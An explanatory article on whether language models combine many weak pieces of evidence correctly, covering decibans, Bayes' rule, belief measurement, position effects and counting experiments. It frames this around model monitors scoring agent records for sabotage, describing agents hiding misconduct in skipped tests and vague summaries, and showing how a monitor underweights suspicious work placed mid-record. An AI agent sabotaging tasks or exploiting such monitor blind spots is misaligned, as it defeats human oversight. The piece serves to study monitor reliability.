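# Do Language Models Combine Many Weak Pieces of Evidence Correctly?

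## What does it mean to pool weak evidence correctly?

Pooling evidence means combining separate pieces of information into one judgment about whether a claim is true. Sometimes one piece is enough, such as a DNA match that places a suspect at the scene, but often the judgment has to rest on many pieces that would each be unconvincing alone. A doctor pools weak evidence when a slight fever, an unusual blood count and a detail of the patient's family history together suggest a rare disease.

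Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this kind of reading, and some of it concerns other AI systems. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers or completed work. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and a model monitor is a language model that reads the record of an agent's actions and scores how worrying it is. Agents that misbehave seldom say so, but the record may contain an unexplained file access, a skipped test and a rather vague summary, scattered through hundreds of pages of ordinary work. The monitor's score should reflect all of them together.

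Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces of about a word or less. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Many current windows can hold a long book, so the evidence usually fits. Probability theory gives a fairly exact standard for judging whether a model uses that evidence correctly.

### Weight of evidence

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good uses the example of a die that may be loaded to show a six one time in three. A fair die shows a six one time in six, so a six is twice as probable if the die is loaded, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. Any result other than a six has a ratio of 4/5 and counts a little against loading.

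Bayes' rule turns likelihood ratios into changes of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Someone who thinks the die is as likely to be loaded as not starts with odds of 1. Seeing a six doubles the odds to 2, a probability of two thirds, and a second six doubles them again to 4, a probability of 80%.

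Long strings of multiplications are a nuisance, and logarithms turn them into sums. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence. Its usual unit is the deciban (dB), which is ten times the base-10 logarithm:

weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 has a weight of 10 dB, a ratio of 100 has a weight of 20 dB, and a ratio of 2 has a weight of about 3 dB. A ratio of 1 has zero weight, and evidence against the hypothesis has negative weight. In Good's words, "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". For the suspect die, each six adds 3.01 dB and each other throw subtracts 0.97 dB. Seven sixes in twenty throws therefore give 7 × 3.01 − 13 × 0.97, or about 8.5 dB, which multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by about seven.

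Alan Turing introduced the deciban (dB) in 1940 or 1941 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where Good became his statistical assistant. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes how the codebreakers used it to judge whether German naval operators had enciphered two messages at the same machine setting. If they had, and the messages were correctly aligned one above the other, the letters in a given place matched about one time in 17. Otherwise they matched one time in 26. A single match has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, or 1.8 dB, and a mismatch subtracts less than 0.1 dB. The messages ran to 200 letters at most. Twelve matches and 188 mismatches, about what a true pair of that length would produce, add up to less than 5 dB, which only about triples the odds. Turing got more evidence from the same messages by scoring runs of matching letters as units. This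 worked because matches cluster in real text. When the same word stands in the same place in both messages, all its letters match.

The clusters matter because the weights of separate items can't always simply be added. Good notes that the weights of two items add when the items are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Throws of a die meet this condition, because once it is known whether the die is loaded, one throw gives no information about the next. Neighbouring letters in a message don't meet it, so they require a more general rule, in which the weight of two items together equals the weight of the first plus the weight of the second for someone who already knows the first. If the second item only repeats what that person already knows, it adds no weight.

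### Fifty weak signs

A piece of evidence is weak if its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose a monitor is looking for a kind of sabotage that occurs in one record in 10,000, and the record it is checking contains 50 independent signs, each 1.2 times as probable in a sabotaged record as in an honest one. One sign provides 0.79 decibans of evidence and raises the probability of sabotage from 0.010% to 0.012%. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) puts the smallest change that human intuition can directly perceive at about a deciban or half a deciban, so a person would barely notice the effect of one sign.

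Together, the fifty items weigh 39.6 dB, which is a ratio of 1.2^50, or about 9,100. A prior of 1 in 10,000 is about −40 dB, so the total is about −0.4 dB, just below even odds at 0 dB. Fifty items that are each very weak evidence therefore raise the probability from 0.01% to about 48%.

The calculation assumes that the fifty signs are all the relevant evidence. Signs that could have appeared but didn't are evidence too, like the throws that are not sixes. If a sign appears in 60% of sabotaged records and 50% of honest ones, its presence has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, but its absence has a ratio of 0.8, or −0.97 dB. With 50 such signs present and 41 absent, the total is almost zero. A monitor that collects only suspicious items will find some in any long record, so the example applies only if leaving out absent signs has not biased the list.

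Getting to 48% takes three steps. Finding is noticing an item in the text, weighing is judging how much it tells, and combining is adding its weight to the rest. Any of them can fail while the other two work, and the failures are expensive:

| What happens to the 50 signs | Total weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| The reader finds all of them, weighs them correctly and adds the weights | 39.6 dB | about 48% |
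| The reader finds only ten | 7.9 dB | about 0.06% |
| The reader finds all of them but halves every weight | 19.8 dB | about 1% |
| The reader finds and weighs them correctly but averages the weights | 0.8 dB | about 0.01% |

Averaging is an easy mistake to make. A pile of unimpressive items leaves an unimpressive impression, however high the pile.

It is hard to tell from a wrong final answer what caused it. A model that finds only 25 of the 50 signs and weighs them properly ends up near 1%, and so does a model that finds all 50 but gives each half its proper weight. Errors can also cancel, so a model that finds 25 signs and gives each double weight reaches the correct 48%. To locate a fault, an experimenter has to test the steps separately, for instance by asking the model to list the signs it noticed, asking it to judge one sign alone, or giving it a list of weights and asking only for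 the total.

Psychologists met the same problem with people. In the bookbag-and-poker-chip task, people watch someone draw coloured chips from one of two bags with different mixtures and estimate after each draw which bag it is. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted this task for language models. In the early experiments with people, estimates moved in the right direction but not far enough. The main cause was probably that people understood roughly how much evidence one chip provided but failed to combine the evidence from several chips.

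### Tests that a correct pooler passes

Several properties follow from the arithmetic, and experimenters can test for each of them.

The order in which the items are presented should make no difference, since a sum is the same in any order. The order in which events happened can still be evidence. For example, a deletion that follows an audit request looks worse than one that precedes it. Good advises human judges to imagine that the evidence had arrived in some other order. With a model, we can actually change the order and compare the results. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the biology benchmark EDB-Bio, does this by placing one convincing result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items, filling the other places with the same neutral material, and comparing the resulting probabilities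 in decibans.

When two pieces of evidence are independent, their combined weight should equal the sum of their separate weights. Igoe and colleagues test this with an experimental result that supports a hypothesis and an artificial mirror image of it that counts equally strongly against the hypothesis. They show the model each result alone and then both together, and measure how far the change in belief from seeing both differs from the sum of the two separate changes. They also present the pair in both orders and average the two measurements, so that the effect of order isn't mistaken for a failure to add the weights correctly.

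Dependent items should normally count for less. Suppose that the 50 signs turn out to be 25 signs that two logging programs each recorded once. The evidence then weighs 19.8 dB and the right answer is about 1%, but a reader who counts every entry separately still arrives at 48%. This is double counting, and it makes weak evidence look strong without any single item being wrong. (Dependence can occasionally work the other way: two halves of a password may mean little apart and a great deal together.)

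Finally, updates should be the right size, which has to be judged against outcomes. Suppose a model raises its belief in a hypothesis by 6 dB after reading some item. Among hypotheses that started at the same belief, those that get such a rise should turn out true at odds 6 dB higher than those whose evidence left the model's belief unchanged. Igoe and colleagues summarize this match as a slope. A slope of 1 means the updates are right on average, a slope below 1 means the model overreacts, and a slope above 1 means it underreacts.

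A reader can do well on some of these tests and badly on another. The reader who halves every weight gives the same answer whatever order the signs come in, and adds the weights of any pair perfectly. But on the record with fifty signs, this reader is wrong by a factor of about 50, and only a comparison with outcomes or known likelihood ratios would reveal the error.

### How to read a model's belief

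These formulas need a number for the model's belief. In this literature, *belief* usually implies little about what happens inside the model. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer too much to their users, defines a model's beliefs as the probability estimates that a prompt elicits from it, and does not assume that they match any internal state.

There are two common ways to get a probability from a model. One is to ask for a probability and use the number the model states. The other is to ask a question with fixed answers and read the probability the model assigns to each answer token. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses both. To find out whether a candidate animal fits a series of questions and answers, it asks the model for "Yes" or "No" and rescales the two token probabilities to sum to 1. For reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, it asks for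 stated probabilities instead.

A model may favour option A merely because it is option A, so Samanta and colleagues ask every multiple-choice question several times, rotate the answers through the positions, and average out the preference. A worse problem is that token probabilities depend on the text before the answer, which makes them hard to interpret without the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models on four question sets fixed and changed only that text. The average confidence read from the tokens was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which of stated and token confidence had the smaller calibration error.

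Stated probabilities are rather more reliable, at least in strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 different questions about the same case. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a bet or a decision. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. If a model has something like a belief about a case, one hidden number should predict all its answers. For the most capable models, it predicted them well, and a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers combined. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

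Even a good measurement captures only one of the answers a model might give. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which reasoning text the model happened to write. Experimenters who want to detect a shift as small as a deciban therefore have to ask each question more than once.

Rounding is a problem specific to weak evidence. Igoe and colleagues collected about 13,000 stated probabilities from each model and found fewer than 100 distinct values per model. Near 50%, one of the fifty signs should move a belief to about 54.5%, a change large enough to show in whole percentages. Near 1 in 10,000, the correct change is two thousandths of a percentage point. If a model answers "1%" both before and after seeing the sign, the experimenter cannot tell whether it ignored the sign or rounded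 away the change. Log-odds do not solve the rounding problem, but they make changes from different starting probabilities comparable. The weight a model gives to an item is its log-odds after reading the item minus its log-odds before. The subtraction largely removes the effect of the model's initial opinion.

### Scoring the probabilities

The experiments repeatedly use three measures. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25, which is the score to beat when true and false cases are equally common. When events are rare, a forecaster can score well without detecting any of them. For example, someone who always answers 0% to the question about sabotage gets 0.0001.

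AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks true cases above false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true. For example, about 70% of the claims that a calibrated model puts at 70% are true.

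A model can rank claims perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives 51% to every true claim and 49% to every false one, its AUROC is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Always answering 50% is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set but provides no ranking. This difference matters for pooling because a model that halves the weight of every piece of evidence still ranks the records in the same order if they share a prior, so its AUROC doesn't change. But halving the weights can reduce a correct probability of 48% to 1%, in which case an alarm set to go off at 10% would not go off.

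### Why Bayes' rule, and what it takes for granted

One argument for using Bayes' rule as the standard is that it is the best way to use information. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) notes that updating by the rule allows optimal control in environments an agent can only partly observe. Another argument is consistency. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance as well. Anyone can sell it a ticket on each outcome for 60 cents, pay one dollar on the winning ticket, and keep 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures a model's incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit that can be made against its forecasts. It found substantial incoherence in forecasts about stock returns, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase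 that incoherence tenfold. The method doesn't require knowing what actually happened, so it is useful when the outcome is unknown or still in the future.

But a model can be perfectly coherent and still badly wrong about the world, because Bayes' rule doesn't supply the likelihoods. The likelihoods for a die follow from its description, but when an agent's summary contains a vague sentence, nobody knows how much more often saboteurs write such sentences than honest agents do.

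Forensic scientists have argued over this for years, since many of them report likelihood ratios to courts. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, the statisticians Lund and Iyer (2017) point out that the probability of the evidence "if the defendant is not the source" depends on who else might be the source and how likely each of those people is, so different reasonable assumptions give different ratios. They write that even career statisticians cannot objectively single out one model as authoritative, and they recommend reporting the range of ratios that reasonable models produce.

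With weak evidence, the range of plausible posteriors can be enormous, because small errors in the ratios compound with every item. If the true ratio of each of the fifty signs is 1.1 instead of 1.2, the posterior is about 1%. If it is 1.3, the posterior is 98%. Few people could tell by intuition which of these ratios is right. So a model that answers 5% or 90% on a real record of this kind has not clearly made a mistake, and an experimenter needs more than a personal estimate of the ratios to show that it has.

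Artificial tasks provide the most direct standard for judging whether evidence is pooled correctly. In a coin-flipping task, Samanta and colleagues can calculate the right answer after every flip. If all biases of the coin are equally probable at the start, eight heads in ten flips give a 75% chance of heads on the next. No such formula exists for their tasks on social conflicts and medical urgency, so they check for invariance instead. For example, the verdict on a quarrel should stay the same whether the person describing it sounds apologetic or defensive, if the facts are the same.

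## Does it matter where in the text a piece of evidence stands?

A system that combines evidence correctly gives a piece of evidence the same weight wherever it appears in a text. But language models often use a fact better when it is near the beginning or end than when it is in the middle. This is a position effect, a change in an item's weight caused only by its position. Extra weight for what comes first is called primacy, and extra weight for what comes last is called recency.

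Most experiments on position test how well a model finds evidence, usually by asking it to find a single fact. In these tests, position had a large effect on some models in 2023, but by late 2026 the effect was small for the largest models tested. These tests don't show whether the effect is also small when a model has to combine fifty weak signs.

### Lost in the middle

By 2023 several language models could process thousands of tokens at once, but it was unclear how well they used them. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested six models on two tasks. The first imitates a search engine that passes its results to a language model. The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and presented each one with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the rest were distractors that a search system had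 ranked as highly relevant to the question. They then moved the answer passage while keeping the same distractors in the same order, so only its position could explain a change in accuracy.

With 20 passages, four of the models answered these percentages of the questions correctly:

| Place of the answer passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
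| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

Plotted on a graph, each row forms a U, but some are deeper than others. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth. With no passages, it answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, slightly more than it did with twenty passages and the answer in the middle. With only the passage containing the answer, it reached 88.3%. For Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, accuracy differed by less than five points between the best and worst positions. The other two models, versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 with longer context windows, had almost the same curves as the originals.

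The second task removes nearly everything that makes language difficult. The model gets a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, along with the first identifier from one pair, and has to return the second. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly. The long-window GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6% when the pair was at the worst position in the longest list. Its accuracy rose to 100% when the researchers put the identifier to look for before the list as well as after it. These models process text from left to right, so if the question comes only at the end, they process the whole list before they reach it. Repeating the question in this way barely changed the results with Wikipedia passages.

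Liu and colleagues also tested whether the U arose because the models had learned to expect the best search results first. The U remained when they shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, and when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which made the questions easier. MPT-30B showed the U even before it was trained to follow instructions, and the gap was larger then, so that training didn't cause the U. The U did depend on model size. The smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), showed only recency, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters had a U.

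Psychologists have known about a similar curve in human memory for more than a century. People who hear a list of words and then try to recall it tend to remember the first and last words best.

### Other shapes, smaller gaps

Later researchers didn't always find the U-shaped pattern. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long texts, placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models mostly did best with facts near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the beginning.

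In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the disagreement to how full the context window is. They tested six open models, with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, by placing a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant material and lengthening the material until it filled the window. When the input took up no more than half the window, all the models were more accurate if the relevant text was at the beginning or end than if it was in the middle. Beyond that, the advantage of the beginning faded but that of the end remained, so accuracy depended mainly on how close the relevant text was to the end.

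The task can also change which positions are hardest. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long-document reading, models did worst in the middle on tasks involving words or paragraphs, but most did best there when they had to identify a sentence missing from a document. *MGAL* attributes this to shallow cues, such as words the missing sentence shared with its neighbours, and warns against taking it as evidence that models understand the middle well.

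Some models show a primacy effect and almost no other effect of position. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about a picture with the help of ten retrieved passages. Accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher when the passage with the answer came first than when it came last, and the middle was usually about as bad as the end. The gap was no smaller without the picture, so the picture wasn't the cause. A model with 32 billion parameters still had a gap of 10.5 points.

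The wrong answers show a strong preference for the first passage. When the passage with the answer came last, one of the models often took its answer from a distractor instead. The researchers had put the distractor that matched the question worst in first place and the one that matched it best in ninth. The model took its answer from the worst match 73 times and from the best match only 7 times.

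These are all controlled tests with one useful passage among useless ones, and real systems are messier. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system selects passages from a large collection and a language model answers from them. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) first reproduced a shallow version of the U with Qwen 2.5 7B. Accuracy was 80.8% with the useful passage in the first of five places, 79.0% in the second and 82.7% in the last. They then moved around a misleading passage, which looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. It led the model to answer 36–44% of the time when it was at the beginning or end, and 28–34% of the time when it was in between. So passages at the beginning or end have more influence, whether they help or mislead.

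Search systems tend to rank both helpful and misleading passages highly. For more than 60% of the questions, the top ten results from the better search systems included at least one strongly misleading passage. Moving the top results to the positions the model favours therefore promoted both kinds together, so the position effect, though still present, made little difference to accuracy. On Qwen 2.5 7B this gave 71.7% accuracy, against 71.0% for random order, and none of the arrangements differed significantly from random order on any of the four models tested.

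The most direct update of the 2023 experiment is *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026). It repeated the design with 20 passages and the same five places on models that included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters). Most curves were still U-shaped, but in English the best and worst places differed by only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V4. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 6.8 points. The gap was sometimes larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

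Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random instead of choosing the most tempting ones. With 500 questions per position, a two-point gap is ten answers, so chance could account for some of the remaining difference between positions. Still, GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point drop does not indicate how much position affects the large models of 2026.

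Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, flattened the curves of two DeepSeek models further. To see why, the researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. Without thinking, the model failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38% of these cases, and in 28% it cited passages but missed the most relevant one. The rest had no clear explanation. Thinking therefore seems to help with comparing passages as well as finding them.

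### Where the U comes from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a text in layers. Each token starts as a list of numbers that represents it. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token's numbers by mixing in a weighted average of other tokens' numbers, with weights that add up to 1. Under causal masking, a token's update can use only the numbers of that token and earlier ones. The model predicts the next token from the numbers at the last position, so a piece of evidence can influence the answer only if its information reaches that position.

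Causal masking alone favours the beginning. Consider a text of three tokens in which each token spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. But the second token is now half first token, and when the next layer averages the three again, the first token gets counted several times. It can reach the last position by three routes: directly, by way of the second token, or by moving to the third position in the first layer and staying there. The second token has two routes and the third has one. The shares work out like this:

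| Share in the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| After two layers, if each token keeps half of its old numbers at every layer | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network with only causal attention, and under mild limits on its weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text.

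A second force pulls the other way. Transformers need some means of telling how far apart two tokens are, and the common methods reduce attention to distant tokens. For one simple method, which subtracts a penalty m for each token of distance, Wu and colleagues calculated where influence peaks after t layers:

distance from the last token = t / (eᵐ − 1)

With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.1, the peak lies about 230 tokens before the end. Doubling the number of layers doubles this distance, and a larger penalty shortens it. In an experiment with small attention networks trained to look up one of eight items, the target appeared in each position equally often. Deeper networks favoured earlier items more, as the theory predicts.

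But the theory also predicts that very deep models would take almost all their information from the first token, and they don't. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theory left out residual connections. In a real transformer, each layer adds its result to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them, which lets the last token keep much of its own information. The bottom row of the table gives a small example. If each token keeps half of its old numbers at every layer, three tokens and two layers are enough to produce a U shape.

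Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how much each layer of real models keeps and how much it mixes in, and used this to predict each token's influence on the output. They compared the predictions with measured influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection. The average mismatch was 0.09, where 0 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

This U-shaped pattern appears even without training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found it in a 24-layer network with random weights, and it looked almost the same with and without rotary position encoding, a common way of marking the distance between tokens. After normal training the U remained, with added spikes where one document ended and another began.

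An untrained network can't answer questions, however, so these studies measure how strongly a small change in an input token affects the output. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between that influence and accuracy for future work. GPT-5.2 presumably has a causal mask too, yet its accuracy barely changes with position. The architecture may give a model a positional bias that good training can mostly overcome.

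Models without a causal mask help test whether the mask causes primacy. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in text in any order and lets every token draw on all the others. In *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026), it found facts perfectly at all positions in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. In longer texts, far beyond the 2,000 tokens it was trained on, it did better near the end but showed no advantage for the beginning. That fits the idea that causal masking causes primacy. But Liu, Lin and colleagues had earlier tested Flan-UL2, which also reads its input in both directions. On texts within its training length, its scores at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points. On longer texts, it did better at the beginning and end than in the middle. So causal masking is probably not the only source of primacy.

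### Attention sinks and training

In many transformers, the first token receives a large share of the attention even when it means almost nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. One explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. Wu and colleagues connect sinks with their theorem. The usual formula for the weights never gives exactly zero, so a token that every later token can see keeps gaining influence from layer to layer.

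In a second paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose that the U is a reasonable response to the demands of training. Some texts require a model to use information from anywhere earlier in the text, while others mostly require what it has just read. To test this, they trained two versions of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on tasks that psychologists give to people, using lists of 64 words.

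In free recall, the model has to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally. In running span, it has to repeat only the last one to seven words. Models trained on free recall started from the beginning of the list, while models trained on running span remembered the end best. When the GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks together, they recalled the full list more accurately at the beginning and end than in the middle.

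The recency effect is easy to explain, since the running span task rewards remembering the end of the list. The primacy effect is harder to explain, because free recall rewards all positions equally, but it seems to depend on reading from left to right. An older kind of network that reads one word at a time also showed primacy, while T5, which reads in both directions, was about equally likely to start recalling anywhere in the list.

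The researchers then disrupted the layers with strong attention sinks. Free recall became worse along the whole list, especially at the first word, while running span hardly changed. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shaped curve disappeared completely. Attention sinks therefore appear to help a model retrieve from the whole text, but with a bias towards its beginning.

The evidence for primacy in free recall is weaker than it looks, because the models recalled nearly every word. Primacy showed mainly in which word they recalled first, and starting at the beginning is a natural way to recite a list. After training on both tasks, the Llama model's recall was still almost perfect, although it began to start from either end of the list. The experiments show that training can produce a U-shaped curve in small models, but not how much of the curve in a large commercial model has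 the same cause.

The two explanations fit together fairly well. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data in which the target was always first or last, accuracy was higher at both ends of the input than in the middle, a pattern that did not appear when the training targets were evenly spread. Causal masking seems to make some position biases easier to learn than others, and the training data determines which of them the model learns.

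Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, tested for position effects that neither long texts nor a difficult task could explain. They moved a window of ten words along eight texts, so that each word stood once in every position, and measured how much each position contributed to predicting the next word in every layer of four older models, the largest being Llama-3-8B. If position made no difference, the last two words would account for 20% of the total. They accounted for 30–40% in the early layers, and in the final layer almost everything came from the last word. The first words had a small extra influence, which was strongest in the early layers. Scrambling the words left the pattern almost unchanged, so it came from the models rather than the meaning of the texts. With windows of 50 words, the words in the middle contributed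 less than those at either end.

This is compatible with the theory that depth favours the beginning, because the two concern different things. The theory tracks a token's information as it moves between positions, while Rahimi and colleagues measure how important each position is at a given layer. By the late layers, much of the information from early words has moved to later positions, and the model predicts from the last one. The last position can therefore matter most even when much of its information came from the beginning.

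### One planted fact and fifty weak signs

A test with one planted fact can miss a large error in how a model combines evidence. Suppose a model gives evidence in the middle of a text half its proper weight. A sentence that states the answer outright might provide perhaps 60 dB of evidence. At half weight it still provides 30 dB, or odds of a thousand to one if the model started at even odds. The model answers correctly wherever the sentence appears, so the test shows no position effect.

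The fifty signs of sabotage have no such reserve. If the model gives full weight to the first ten and the last ten but half weight to the thirty between them, the total falls from 39.6 dB to 27.7 dB, and the probability of sabotage falls from 48% to about 6%. Even if the middle signs keep 80% of their weight, the probability is only 23%. In pooling, every item that the model underweights lowers the total, and no later item makes up for the loss.

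Simple oversights are less harmful, at least when they are rare. If a model overlooked 3% of the signs, about the size of the gaps that Li and colleagues measured in English, it would lose one or two of the fifty and arrive at about 41%. So position would be a minor problem if models found weak signs as reliably as they find planted facts. But a retrieval question tells the model what to look for, whereas a monitor has to notice by itself that the agent skipped a test on page 212 and recognise that this might matter. In the task with random identifiers, telling a model in advance which identifier it needed raised its accuracy from 45.6% at its worst position to 100%.

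Veseli and colleagues come closer to separating the steps of pooling. They paired each reasoning question with a simpler question about one of the facts it required. For example, a model might read that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, and the simpler one asks whether Julie is younger than Julian. When the researchers counted only the cases in which the model got the simpler question right, most of the position effect in reasoning disappeared. This suggests that position mainly affects whether the model finds the facts. But the facts were always together in one short passage, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model combines facts that are far apart.

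Liu, Gu and colleagues did put evidence in two places at once. They took 240 questions for which they had two passages containing the answer and placed one or both among ten passages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of their three main models, scored as follows:

| Places of the answer passages | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50.8% |
| 5th | 37.5% |
| 10th | 34.6% |
| 1st and 5th | 51.3% |
| 1st and 10th | 53.8% |
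| 5th and 10th | 41.7% |

Adding a second answer passage in tenth place to one in first place raised the score by three points, which could be due to chance. The small gain isn't a fault by itself. Both passages nearly always came from the same Wikipedia article and gave the same answer, so a model that combined evidence correctly would also gain little from the second. The gap between the first and last rows is harder to excuse, because the model scored nine points lower with two answer passages, in fifth and tenth place, than with one in first place. It used the larger amount of evidence less well because of where the passages stood.

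In a retrieval test, a model can safely ignore everything except the answer passage. Some researchers have taken the U as a reason to cut the middle out of long texts. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) objects that models can still use information that is hard to use, and that cutting the middle removes the answer whenever the answer is there. Aggregation tests such as Oolong have no distractors to remove, because the model has to draw a conclusion from many labelled items and every item counts. In the sabotage example, cutting the middle thirty signs would leave 15.8 dB of evidence and a probability of about 0.4%.

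Position can also shift a model's belief when the evidence is balanced. Suppose a record contains 25 signs of sabotage and 25 equally strong signs of honesty, which should cancel out. If the signs of sabotage are near the two ends and the model gives the signs in the middle only half their proper weight, the total is 9.9 dB toward sabotage, and the odds of sabotage rise almost tenfold. Reversing the arrangement lowers them by the same factor. When the two kinds of sign are randomly mixed, the error mostly cancels, much as it did for the helpful and misleading passages of Cuconasu and colleagues. But the signs in agents' records are not randomly mixed. An agent may do all its suspicious work in one stretch, and if that stretch is in the middle of a long record, the monitor gives it too little weight.

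To measure such losses, an experimenter has to estimate directly how much weight the model gives each position in the text. One way, used in a study of letter counting, is to give the model many items that should count equally and calculate from its answers how much each position contributed.

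## Can models add up many small items of equal weight?

The simplest pooling task gives every item the same weight, so the right answer depends only on a count. The model doesn't have to judge how strong each piece of evidence is, and if the items are single letters, they are also easy to find. The remaining errors are mostly failures to combine the items.

Small open models fail to add up many items of equal weight when they answer directly, but do much better when they write out the count first. Larger models handle short lists well but lose accuracy when there are hundreds or thousands of items. Writing everything out also becomes a problem at that length.

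### One letter at a time

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) adapts a type of task that psychologists use to study how people and animals accumulate evidence. The model sees one letter per conversation turn, then has to choose which of two target letters appeared more often. The standard sequence has 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other, in random order. Other versions had 20 or 60 letters, a larger or smaller majority, or some irrelevant letters mixed in. The researchers filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply to every letter before the last, so it saw the whole sequence. They then collected two answers from the same conversation, one given directly and one after thinking.

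According to the prompt, one target makes up about 55% of the letters and the other about 45%. If the letters were independent draws, each would have a likelihood ratio of 55/45, or 0.87 dB, which is very close to the weight of one of the fifty signs of sabotage. But the model only has to decide which letter appeared more often, so keeping a running difference between the two counts is enough to answer perfectly.

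To find out how much each position influenced the answer, the researchers fitted a regression for each model:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + error

Here T is the number of letters. Each x is +1 if the letter at that position is one target, −1 if it is the other, and 0 if it is irrelevant. The model's final preference, y, is its score for the +1 target minus its score for the −1 target, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds it gives the two answers. The constant b absorbs any fixed preference for one of them. The regression estimates the weights w from up to 200 sequences, with a small penalty on large weights to keep the estimates stable. Because the order is random, the letter at position 7 varies between sequences, and w₇ measures how far that letter moves the model's log-odds on average.

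So w is the weight of evidence that the model in effect gives to each position. Correct counting requires the same w everywhere.

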